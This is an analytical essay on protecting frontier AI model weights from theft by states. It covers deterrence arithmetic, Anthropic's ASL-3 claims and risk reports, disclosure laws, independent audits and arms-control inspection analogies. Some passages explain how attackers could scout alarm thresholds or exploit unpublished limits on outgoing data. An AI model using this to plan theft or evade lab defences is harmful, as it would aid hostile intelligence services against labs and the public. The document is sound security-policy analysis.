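Scouting can show the attacker how to evade a lab's defences as well as how strong they are. If the attacker learns where the alarm thresholds are and its chance against a hardened lab rises from 10 to 20 percent, its expected gain from attacking becomes 13, and it goes ahead. Defences that depend on secrecy therefore work poorly against an intelligence service with someone inside the lab. A hardware limit on outgoing data would still work after a spy had seen it, and the spy's report might be more persuasive than anything the lab could publish. Stolen information is easier to believe because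 its owner didn't choose to send it, as with the secrets that John Walker sold to Moscow.

Spies and scouts still make mistakes, as the professional hackers in the Tularosa study did when they tried to pick out the decoys. An attacker might overestimate or underestimate a lab's defences, and the lab won't know which. The scouts' report may also never reach the officials who approve the attack, whereas a public signal might reach them.

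### No confirmed theft of weights

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment for governments by a large group of independent experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The leaks that RAND counted by 2024 do not suggest theft by a state, because an intelligence service that stole a model would want to keep its copy private. Four explanations fit this record.

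- Deterrence: governments considered stealing weights and decided against it, because they expected to fail or feared the consequences.
- Successful defence: they tried, and the labs stopped them.
- Undetected theft: they succeeded, and either the lab never noticed or it told nobody.
- A cheaper route: they got similar abilities another way, for example through distillation or from models whose makers publish the weights.

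The absence of a public case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Suppose someone thought there was a 30 percent chance that a state had stolen a leading lab's weights, and that only one in five such thefts would have become public by now. The absence of a public case should lower their estimate only to about 26 percent. If four in five would have become public, the estimate should fall to about 8 percent. One in five seems more realistic for theft by a state, because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce it.

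A lab could look well defended, whatever its actual security, if governments had an easier way to get its model's abilities. Suppose the weights are worth 100 to a government, but it can get abilities worth 60 by distillation. Stealing the weights then adds only 40, and the chance of success needed to justify an attack rises from 17 to 42.5 percent. A government that saw a 30 percent chance would leave the lab alone, but it might attack once the lab found a way to prevent distillation or trained a model whose most valuable abilities were hard to distil.

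Deterrence has the least support of the four explanations. States were already pursuing American AI capabilities when Gekker and colleagues consulted their experts, whatever those states had decided about weights. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call security at most labs "remarkably lax" and say that well-resourced states can get at the labs' information. They offer no measurements, but if they are right, successful defence is also an unlikely explanation. The other two explanations are harder to tell apart from outside, because both sides keep secret the evidence that could separate them, such as a lab's record of failed intrusions or a defector's account of what a foreign service holds.

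### The case for staying vulnerable

All of this assumes that keeping rival governments out is desirable. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the world may be safer if the great powers can see and sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects. They expected superpowers to threaten to disable each other's projects rather than let a rival dominate everyone else with superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task. They called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

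Unlike the punishment discussed so far, this threat is a form of denial, because a government would sabotage the project before it succeeded rather than retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

They think such sabotage is possible because the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. The supply of AI chips is also fragile, and protecting all of this would slow a project down. They advise governments not to harden AI development against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic.

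Hendrycks and Khoja answer several critics. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a threat of sabotage might not stop a determined government, because it would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow such a government by making it divert resources to protection, and might push it towards less dangerous methods. David Abecassis warned that AI systems designing their own successors could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections this takes months to years.

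They defend vague threats by arguing that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and yet nobody has taken down its power grid. But outsiders cannot tell whether that threat held attackers back. Soesanto calls this kind of argument circular, because it treats the absence of an attack as proof that deterrence worked without showing how.

For a lab, it matters how much protection against theft also protects against sabotage. A limit on outgoing data stops a thief but leaves a data centre's power supply as vulnerable to sabotage as before. Strict staff vetting and isolated networks would keep out thieves, saboteurs and spies, but they would also make it harder for a rival to see how close the project was to superintelligence, which Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to know.

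They also raise the possibility that preventing theft could make a rival more dangerous. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. In the decision rule, sabotage and war would then be among the alternatives that make up U. If a lab lowers p far enough, the attacker's next-best option may be to attack its data centre.

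Hendrycks and Khoja propose to reduce this danger with data-centre inspections and systems that verify where AI chips are, so that governments no longer depend on spying alone to judge one another's progress. An inspector could see how much computing a project was using without being able to copy its weights. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that governments will need a strong reason to set up such inspections quickly, and they expect the threat of sabotage to provide one.

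## What do AI companies say about their security, and can outsiders check it?

Until governments inspect one another's data centres, a foreign intelligence service can use spies or read what a lab publishes to learn how well the lab guards its model weights. Labs now publish a good deal about security, but most of it describes their plans, and very little would let a reader work out how hard the weights are to steal.

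### Promises about future models

Many labs have written a frontier safety framework, which sets out the tests a company will run and the safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. The number of companies with such a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale. Its 2025 versions recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for a model that could give serious help in making weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. The company addressed these recommendations to the whole industry, because the public is safe only if every lab protects its models to a similar degree. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lists the kinds of control a model with "High" capability needs,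 such as layered defences and limits on staff access, but gives no RAND level. OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for the higher "Critical" category. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, aimed that year to prevent theft by motivated non-state attackers.

These are targets, and most depend on what a future model can do. An outsider who knows that DeepMind will want SL3 once a model passes a certain test still doesn't know what security DeepMind has today. Anthropic has written in more detail about how it currently protects its weights, so its documents are a better test of how much an outsider can learn.

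### Anthropic's claim to have reached ASL-3

Anthropic has its own scale, AI Safety Levels (ASL), which matches safeguards to the danger a model might pose. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards, whose security goal was to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

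Anthropic added more than 100 security controls and described some of them. An employee who needs the model weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. Company devices block software that Anthropic hasn't approved. Some changes to sensitive code need extra review, and Claude helps check the routine ones. Anthropic also said it uses honeypots but didn't describe them.

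The control that Anthropic considered most unusual limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called this limit preliminary and expected the rate to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before somebody noticed. This implies that the limit was not yet that low in May 2025. Anthropic also listed remaining work, including reducing the number of exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

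Anthropic's standard anticipated that 5 to 10% of employees would work on security. The company reported 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent" roles. At a company of 1,000 people, that would be 52 employees, and excluding three of them would put the share below 5%. Outsiders can't see how Anthropic decided which roles to count, and the size of a security team is weak evidence of what it achieves.

### The attackers that ASL-3 leaves out

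ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but cover different attackers. ASL-3 covers criminal gangs, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies, and states that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders".

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anybody who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so a careless new engineer with the right permissions counts as one. ASL-3 doesn't require protection against these insiders, although they are the employees a foreign service would most like to bribe. SL3 is supposed to withstand insiders, so a lab could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3.

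A lab can also truthfully claim to be protected against "most attackers" without stopping any that work for governments. If 1,000 groups try to break into a lab in a year and ten of them work for governments, one that stops only the other 990 is protected against 99% of its attackers.

### The risk reports of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety policy, under which it expects to publish a risk assessment every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has a short appendix on weight security that names ten controls. Three of them are the limit on outgoing data, two-person approval and approved software. The others are:

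- physical security keys for logging in;
- a rule that only approved devices can reach systems containing weights;
- a block on copying weights to cloud storage outside the company's own perimeter;
- hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts;
- barriers between more and less sensitive networks;
- central monitoring that looks for unusual activity;
- automatic refusal of sensitive operations when the request comes from an unapproved network location.

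Anthropic added that it could not yet defend the weights against insiders with access or against states using novel attacks, because this would take more investment than it had made so far.

The August report repeated the list of ten controls, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them without identifying which six. It again excluded skilled state attackers who string together zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker. It also said that no leading AI developer, itself included, could stop such attackers.

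| Document | Attackers left out or limits admitted | What Anthropic names | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 report, May 2025 | States that target it specifically, about ten groups with state-level means, insiders with access | A selection from more than 100 new controls | The actual limit on outgoing data |
| Risk Report, February 2026 | The same three groups | Ten controls | Part of the text on two-person approval, and one whole appendix |
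| Risk Report, August 2026 (as rud.is describes it) | States with new chains of zero-days, insiders with access | The same ten controls | Caveats on six of the ten |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap, October 2026 | No specific level of effectiveness assured against future attackers | Security goals with dates | Passages that staff and the board can read |

Anthropic also gave reasons to expect the problem to get worse, according to a summary by rud.is. The company keeps adding computers from suppliers whose security varies, and AI is making attackers more capable faster than defences mature. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison as Anthropic checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder.

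### A list without strengths

From the ten controls, a reader can learn what kinds of defence Anthropic has, but hardly anything about how strong they are. Anthropic says that its weights run to several terabytes and that its limit on outgoing data makes stealing them slower and easier to detect. That description would fit a limit of one gigabyte a day, at which stealing a three-terabyte model would take more than eight years, but it would also fit a limit of one gigabyte a second, at which the theft would take 50 minutes.

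Publishing a low limit would do Anthropic little harm, because a thief who knows the limit still has to wait. Readers might therefore suspect that the unpublished limit is high, just as an attacker suspects a lab of having weak defences if it says nothing about them. But Anthropic may have left the figure out for other reasons, perhaps because it differs between sites or changes often. The omission doesn't stand out as long as rival labs don't publish a figure either.

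The hourly login is the exception. A thief who steals the login of a powerful cloud account now knows that it should stop working within the hour, which helps the thief plan but doesn't give them more time.

Six of the ten controls listed in August have blacked-out caveats, so an attacker who picks a control at random has a 60% chance of finding one with a caveat, although the caveat may be useless to them. Other readers learn that they can't rely on the list as written, but they can't tell whether the exceptions are trivial, such as a few old laptops, or serious, such as a research cluster with no limit on outgoing data.

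### Who sees the full version

Anthropic says it left parts out of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals with target dates, to protect its intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. It gives the full version to all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board.

A company can't easily keep a document from an intelligence service when its entire staff can read it. Suppose that a lab has 3,000 employees and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of passing the document to a foreign government. The chance that at least one of them does is 26%, and if the individual chance is one in 1,000, it is 95%. Redactions of this kind will probably keep details from criminals and competitors for longer than from a state. (Anthropic presumably keeps its most sensitive details, such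 as alarm settings, out of anything that all its staff can read.)

Anthropic has sometimes asked outsiders to check what it removed from its public reports. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed the missing passages to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and asked whether it had been right to remove them. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also saw five passages missing from the public version of the February 2026 report, but that review concerned AI research by AI systems, not the security of weights.

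In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) praised Anthropic in August for revealing alarming things it didn't have to. He was somewhat reassured, assuming Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. The public has no way to test that assumption for weight security.

### Goals with dates

Outsiders can check a company's deadlines more easily than its defences. In 2026 Anthropic planned a project on isolated networks. In May it moved the deadline for the first phase from the middle of that month to the end of September, so that the people involved could work on more general improvements. Anthropic also said that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

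In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal. It had built a prototype of its main working systems under extreme security, mostly to measure how much the security would reduce productivity, and had postponed the accompanying physical security. It planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. It also added goals for the physical security of its data centres, now that it is building more of its own. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027.

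This public record shows that a deadline slipped and that the isolated network was still a prototype in October 2026. Outsiders can't tell how good the prototype is, because Anthropic both sets the goals and decides whether it has met them.

A foreign intelligence service can also use the dates to decide when to attack. Suppose it sees a 50% chance of stealing weights worth 100 this winter, but only a 10% chance of stealing weights worth 200 once the improvements are in place. If an operation costs 5 and the expected punishment is 2, it would gain 43 by attacking now and 13 by waiting. Anthropic's forecast is another reason to attack early, since the company thinks its AI might be able to do the work of large, top-tier research teams as early as the start of 2027, before the July deadline. An intruder who gets in early might also stay until the better model is ready.

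A lab that cared only about deterring theft would finish its security work before announcing it. Anthropic publishes its security goals partly to put pressure on itself, because a public deadline makes its departments cooperate. This is what Fearon calls tying hands, except that the audience is mostly the company's own staff.

### The dispute over ASL-3

Critics have challenged Anthropic's security claims by comparing them with the text of its own policy. Their first complaint was that in May 2025, days before announcing that it had reached ASL-3, Anthropic amended the standard so that it no longer covered insiders with access to the weights. Anyone could confirm the change by comparing the two versions, but the text can't show whether Anthropic made it because it would otherwise have failed the standard.

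A complaint later that year was harder to settle. Anthropic runs its models largely on computers owned by cloud companies, including Amazon and Google, and Google also competes with it in AI. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers corporate espionage. Critics argued that a determined team inside a cloud company could probably extract model weights from machines in the company's own buildings, and that Anthropic was therefore probably not meeting the standard.

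An Anthropic employee replied publicly that, in their view, ASL-3 did cover workers at partner companies who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to weights. They believed Anthropic met the standard in letter and spirit, but added that the decision was not theirs and they didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security.

The published text lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers that ASL-3 must withstand, and Anthropic says that partners must have equivalent controls, such as protection against insiders and records of who did what. But it is unclear from the text whether a technician at a cloud company would count as a corporate spy, whom the standard covers, or as an insider with standing access to systems that process weights, whom it leaves out. Whether he would succeed depends on encryption, alarms and staff checks,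 and the companies don't publish enough about these for outsiders to judge.

The policy adopted in 2026 has made such arguments harder to conduct, because it gives critics fewer definite promises to hold the company to. Earlier versions listed specific controls that each level required. Anthropic found these lists too rigid and dropped them, while keeping the general aims. It promises that its protections will be at least as rigorous as they are today, but says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, which is fair to admit because attackers keep adapting.

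### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report or get an immediate reply from either company. Gupta's summary of the same article for Hindustan Times, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, attributes the ratings to security reviews. Neither the Reuters story nor Gupta's summary identifies the reviewers or describes what they tested.

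Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". In her view, the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to withstand a country like China, all of which could slow their research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and that the government should require it. According to Gupta, Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that companies and governments had to keep working together, but it did not dispute the rating.

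The rating fits what Anthropic had already published. A lab whose ASL-3 claim excludes insiders with access would fall slightly below SL3 even if it fully met its own standard. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* had also judged the security of leading labs roughly equivalent to SL3. It cited reported breaches, including a hacker's entry into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and the April 2026 incident in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Neither was reported as a theft of weights. The agreement between these judgements is weaker evidence if the people making them talk to the same few insiders.

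The story came in the same week that US officials disclosed that the two companies' AI could break some of the encryption that protects banking, communications and national security information. The National Security Agency called this a significant threat, although officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. A foreign service that expects a model to help it read other governments' secrets will value the weights far more highly, and will try to steal them even with a much lower chance of success.

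### Should a weak lab admit it?

When a lab admits that its defences won't stop a determined state, the harm depends on what the state already believed. An attacker that thought the lab was soft was going to attack anyway, and one that was unsure could scout first. With the figures used earlier, a soft lab that keeps quiet is safe from an attacker that can scout only if the attacker is more than about 94% sure the lab is hardened. After years of public warnings about lab security, few foreign intelligence services are likely to be that confident.

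The admission does spare attackers some scouting, and because scouts sometimes get caught, the lab may lose some early warnings. It could also draw attackers to the honest lab and away from equally weak rivals that kept quiet. Anthropic reduced this effect by saying that no leading developer could stop such attackers, but this was a claim about its competitors as well as itself.

A lab that claims to stop criminals but not states is also telling criminal gangs that they will probably fail. Admitting that it can't stop states may make its claim about criminals easier to believe, since a company that only wanted to impress people would have claimed to stop everyone.

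A lab that has admitted weakness can also be more convincing when it later claims to be strong. Suppose that 50 out of 100 labs are candid and claim to be strong only when they are, while the other 50 always claim to be strong. In each group, one lab in five is strong. The attacker then hears 60 claims of strength, of which 20 are true, so it gives each claim a 33% chance of being true. The attacker in the earlier examples gives up only if it is at least 82.5% sure that the lab is hardened, so none of the claims deters it. But a lab that admitted to being weak last year can't be one of those that always claim strength, so if it now announces that it has become strong, the attacker has good reason to believe it. This advantage would shrink if boastful labs learned to make small, harmless confessions first, and a candid lab can still be mistaken about its own defences.

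AI labs may also have to admit weakness to get government help, because officials have little reason to send scarce experts to a company that insists its defences are good enough. RAND thought that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community, and Rosen argues that the labs need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the US government.

The case for a lab admitting its weaknesses is strongest when the lab says only in general terms which attackers it can't stop. That case doesn't extend to the details, because a state may already assume that the lab can't keep it out but doesn't necessarily know which login system has the flaw.

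### What the law makes companies disclose

Legislators and regulators have started to decide some of what labs disclose. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. Developers may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so readers can at least tell that something is missing. They must also keep the full text for five years.

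Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to define which attackers their security is meant to stop. Signatories give the detailed documents to the EU's AI Office and, where necessary, publish summaries without details that would weaken their defences. Anthropic uses one document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet both the Californian and the European rules, according to the *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models. Its Risk Reports are separate, and may satisfy some legal requirements but don't aim to cover them all.

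The two sets of rules differ on when companies must report a theft. Under the Californian law, companies must tell the state about critical safety incidents, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft leads to death or injury. A foreign intelligence service that copied a model and used it quietly might never trigger a report. The European code asks signatories to report a serious breach, including the loss of weights, to the AI Office within five days. These reports don't inform the public, but they make it less likely that only the thief and the lab know about a theft, which slightly raises the chance of punishment, q. The rule helps only if the lab notices the theft.

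In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission went further by requiring companies with publicly traded shares to disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and to describe every year how they manage cyber risks. The rule applies to Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but not to privately held labs.

Commissioner Hester Peirce voted against it, warning that the annual descriptions could show hackers which companies to attack and how. The final rule partly addressed such objections. Companies don't have to publish technical details that would hamper their response to an incident, and the attorney general can delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety.

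For a lab facing a state, the objection that annual descriptions help attackers is fairly weak. Knowing that the board reviews cyber risk twice a year does not help a hacking team, and a capable intelligence service can find out much more by scouting. An incident notice carries more risk, because an intruder who may still be inside can learn from it that the lab has detected the breach. The intruder can then hide, or hurry to finish copying the weights.

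Laws can also penalise false claims, which would make a company's statements about its security more credible. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risks, which would plausibly include claims about guarding weights. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, where a theft would cost a lab $1 billion, deterring a single attack was worth $500 million to a soft lab. A $1 million fine would hardly discourage such a lab from bluffing, though the loss of reputation might.

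A false security claim also has to be discovered. Russian state hackers used software from SolarWinds, a Texas company, to get into American government agencies in 2020. Three years later the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company, partly over a security statement on its website. In 2024 a judge threw out most of the case but let the claim about that statement go ahead, and in November 2025 the commission dropped it. Investigators could compare the website with the company's internal messages only because a very large breach had already exposed the company. If an AI lab overstates how well it guards its model weights, regulators probably won't look as closely until a theft has come to light.

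## Can an audit vouch for a lab without helping its attackers?

Investigators can usually compare a company's security claims with its internal files only after a breach, but an auditor can do so beforehand. The lab shows a trusted auditor its alarm settings, unrepaired weaknesses and actual limit on outgoing data, and the auditor publishes only a verdict, such as "meets SL4". Attackers then learn how strong the defences are without learning how they work. This is a form of selective disclosure in which someone other than the lab vouches for the result.

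### What a pass is worth

An audit's verdict deters attackers only if weak labs seldom get the same verdict as strong ones. Suppose 90% of strong labs and 20% of weak labs pass an audit. As in the earlier examples, an attempted theft succeeds 10% of the time against a strong lab and 50% against a weak one, and the attacker goes ahead if it expects more than a 17% chance of success. The attacker can't scout the lab first. It initially believes that 30 labs in 100 are strong, so it expects a 38% chance of success.

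Of the 30 strong labs, 27 pass the audit, as do 14 of the 70 weak ones. The attacker is now 66% sure that a passing lab is strong, and its estimated chance of success falls to 24%, which is still high enough to attack. If the 41 labs that passed face a second, independent audit, about 24 strong labs and three weak ones pass again. The attacker is then 90% sure that a lab with two passes is strong, estimates a 14% chance of success, and does not attack.

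| What the attacker learns | How sure it is that the lab is strong | Chance of success it expects | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 38% | Attacks |
| One failed audit | 5% | 48% | Attacks |
| One pass | 66% | 24% | Attacks |
| Two independent passes | 90% | 14% | Stays away |
| Two passes from auditors who pass 80% of weak labs | 35% | 36% | Attacks |
| Two passes, with a 10% chance that the lab controls both auditors | 72% | 21% | Attacks |

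The strong lab's true risk of theft stays at 10% throughout, because the auditors publish nothing a thief can use. By contrast, publishing the details doubled the true risk in the bad case described earlier and deterred no one.

The second pass counts for this much only if the second auditors could have caught what the first ones missed. If they use the same checklist and interview the same people, the estimate stays at 24%. If the audits overlap partly, so that half of the weak labs that passed the first also pass the second, while 95% of the strong ones pass again, the estimate is 19% and the attacker still goes ahead. One harder audit would deter the attacker better than two similar ones. If only 8% of weak labs could pass it, a single pass would be enough.

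Outsiders also have to hear about failed audits. If a lab can hire auditors quietly and publish only the good results, a weak lab that is audited ten times has a 62% chance of getting two passes. When every lab does this, two published passes leave the attacker's estimate at 34%. A lab that wants attackers to believe the result should therefore announce the audit before it starts.

An audit's verdict also goes out of date. Suppose a strong lab has a 1% chance each month of becoming weak, perhaps because it expands in a hurry or takes on a careless supplier. If the attacker was 90% sure after the audit that the lab was strong, its confidence would fall in the ninth month below the 82.5% needed to deter it. An annual audit would therefore leave about three months when the attacker was not deterred. Gekker and colleagues suggest continuous checks instead, and point to American nuclear regulation,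 under which at least two government inspectors work full-time at every operating reactor site.

No verdict helps against the attacker with idle teams and a threshold of 1.5%.

### Lax auditors and the sites they attract

An attacker has to judge the auditor as well as the lab. If auditors pass 80% of weak labs, a pass hardly changes the attacker's estimate of the lab's security, and suspected bias weakens an audit nearly as much. In the last row of the table, the attacker sees a one-in-ten chance that the lab controls both auditors, which is enough that two passes no longer deter it. With these numbers, deterrence fails once the attacker puts that chance above about 3.6%.

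The best evidence about lax certificates comes from the web. In the 2000s, websites could pay a company called TRUSTe for a seal showing visitors that they met certain privacy standards. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites, signed up for their emails with single-use addresses and installed their downloads on test machines. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal.

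Edelman showed with Bayes' rule that a certificate should raise trust in its holder only if trustworthy applicants get it more often than untrustworthy ones. By his counts, TRUSTe's seal was more common among untrustworthy sites, about 0.38% of which had it, compared with about 0.17% of trustworthy sites. An attacker that saw labs earn a certificate at those rates would raise its estimate for a certified lab from 38% to 44%.

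Much of the reason is financial, since TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year for a certificate and earned nothing from a refusal. It relied largely on what sites said about themselves, and in ten years it had reportedly revoked two certificates. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its early members were respectable companies, and Edelman suggests that less trustworthy sites later benefited from the reputation those members had built. None of the 28 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, though he had to judge the sites by their later behaviour.

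TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that on average 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. Those figures don't show whether it turned away the right applicants. TRUSTe had a stronger point in that SiteAdvisor marked sites down for things TRUSTe had no rules about, such as sending too many emails. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that most users would side with SiteAdvisor if the two disagreed. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The study's result also held when he compared only sites that offered downloads or email forms, which had more ways to fail.

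BBBOnLine, a seal run by an American network of consumer bureaus, examined its applicants in more detail and did better. Three of its 287 certified sites in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy, although a difference this size could be chance in so small a group. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog, and later closed to new applicants.

Foreign intelligence services are harder to fool than shoppers, so a lax certificate for labs probably wouldn't deter them or mislead them for years. Labs with weak security would still have just as strong a reason to apply, because they gain the most from scaring thieves off.

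To protect auditors from this pressure, Gekker and colleagues suggest that labs change auditors regularly, that firms which audit a lab shouldn't also advise it, and that governments make spot checks. The United States restricted auditors' consulting work for their clients in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The difficulty is that the people who know enough to audit a lab often earn their living from labs. Some of the paper's authors, for example, disclose that its recommendations could bring their own firm more business.

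### What Anthropic shows its reviewers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets out how outsiders should review the Risk Reports described earlier. The public version of a report can leave out material for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. Anthropic promises to disclose every omission and to give a brief reason where it can. It can withhold material from reviewers only if the law forbids sharing it or if sharing it would end Anthropic's legal right to keep it confidential. Anthropic says it won't withhold a passage from them merely because it is sensitive or might leak.

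The reviewer has 30 days to publish a commentary. It covers whether the report contains enough information, how good the reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees and what would reduce the risk. It also covers the omissions themselves:

- what kind of material is missing, and how much;
- whether the reviewer accepts the stated reasons;
- whether Anthropic has balanced its own interests fairly against the public's;
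- whether anything hidden matters to the reviewer's disagreements with the report.

The reviewer must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what it likes, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

The last item on the list would be especially useful for weight security. A reviewer could say in one sentence whether the caveats that Anthropic blacked out in August are trivial, without describing any of them. An attacker would learn something from that sentence too, but far less than from the caveats.

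Anthropic (2025) tried this when it asked METR to judge the omissions from its pilot report, which covered sabotage by an AI model, not the theft of weights. It published METR's review alongside the report. Anthropic finished its main draft on 20 August and the final version, revised in response to the reviewers, on 26 October. The review took about two months, and a lab's defences can change a good deal in that time.

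The pilot shows that a lab can let outsiders judge what it leaves out of its public reports. It is weaker evidence that this would work for security against states, where the policy has several gaps. An outside review is required only if a report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or one that accompanies a dramatic speed-up in AI progress that is probably due to automated research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decides whether a report meets that test. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time.

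Anthropic's policy makes review compulsory once AI can do the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends security of roughly SL4 for the whole industry at the same point, when states have most reason to steal from labs. Under the policy, reviewers should know how to test models for dangerous abilities and how such tests can mislead, but none of them needs to have broken into a network. Anthropic can divide a report among several reviewers by subject, so it could send the security pages to a specialist, but it hasn't promised to.

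Even a specialist reviewer would only be judging a document. The rules provide for reading the report and asking follow-up questions, but they do not call for the reviewer to attack Anthropic's systems or inspect its servers. A separate outside review, about once a year, checks only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. A lab with poorly guarded weights could pass that review as long as it published its reports on time.

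Anthropic tries to keep reviewers independent. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company, and the people involved can't be relatives, partners or housemates of Anthropic staff. Anthropic also rules out teams that depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income and success, though a firm that earns most of its money from labs could still qualify. It admits that no well-established organisations exist for this kind of work and calls it an experiment.

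### Inspectors who see too much

Governments have struggled with the same problem in arms control for a century. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons when an agreement would save both sides money. A state can always let inspectors in, so fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this. They argue that inspections must reveal enough to catch a cheat, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to use what it has learned in a war or an arms race. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, so the two sides make no deal.

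Iraq is their starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

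Britain between the world wars had a different reason to refuse inspections. Its navy warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, because spies could count them in the shipyards, so no country had to let inspectors in.

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union found a way round the problem while negotiating a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms themselves. The treaty instead relied on more limited visits. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing anything about the design of the others.

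The explanation is convincing as one cause among several, because the cases cover very different periods and rest partly on what officials wrote at the time. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Vaynman argues in a later book that agreements become possible when domestic upheaval makes a rival less predictable, and that states that expect deception then insist on intensive verification.

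Part of the argument also applies to AI labs. A strong lab may refuse an audit for a good reason, such as protecting its training methods, and outsiders may conclude that it is weak, as the Americans misread Iraq. A weak lab has Britain's reason to refuse. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most dangerous where other secrets are close to the thing being inspected. The servers that hold a lab's weights often hold its training techniques too, so checking one device is safer than giving inspectors access to the whole building.

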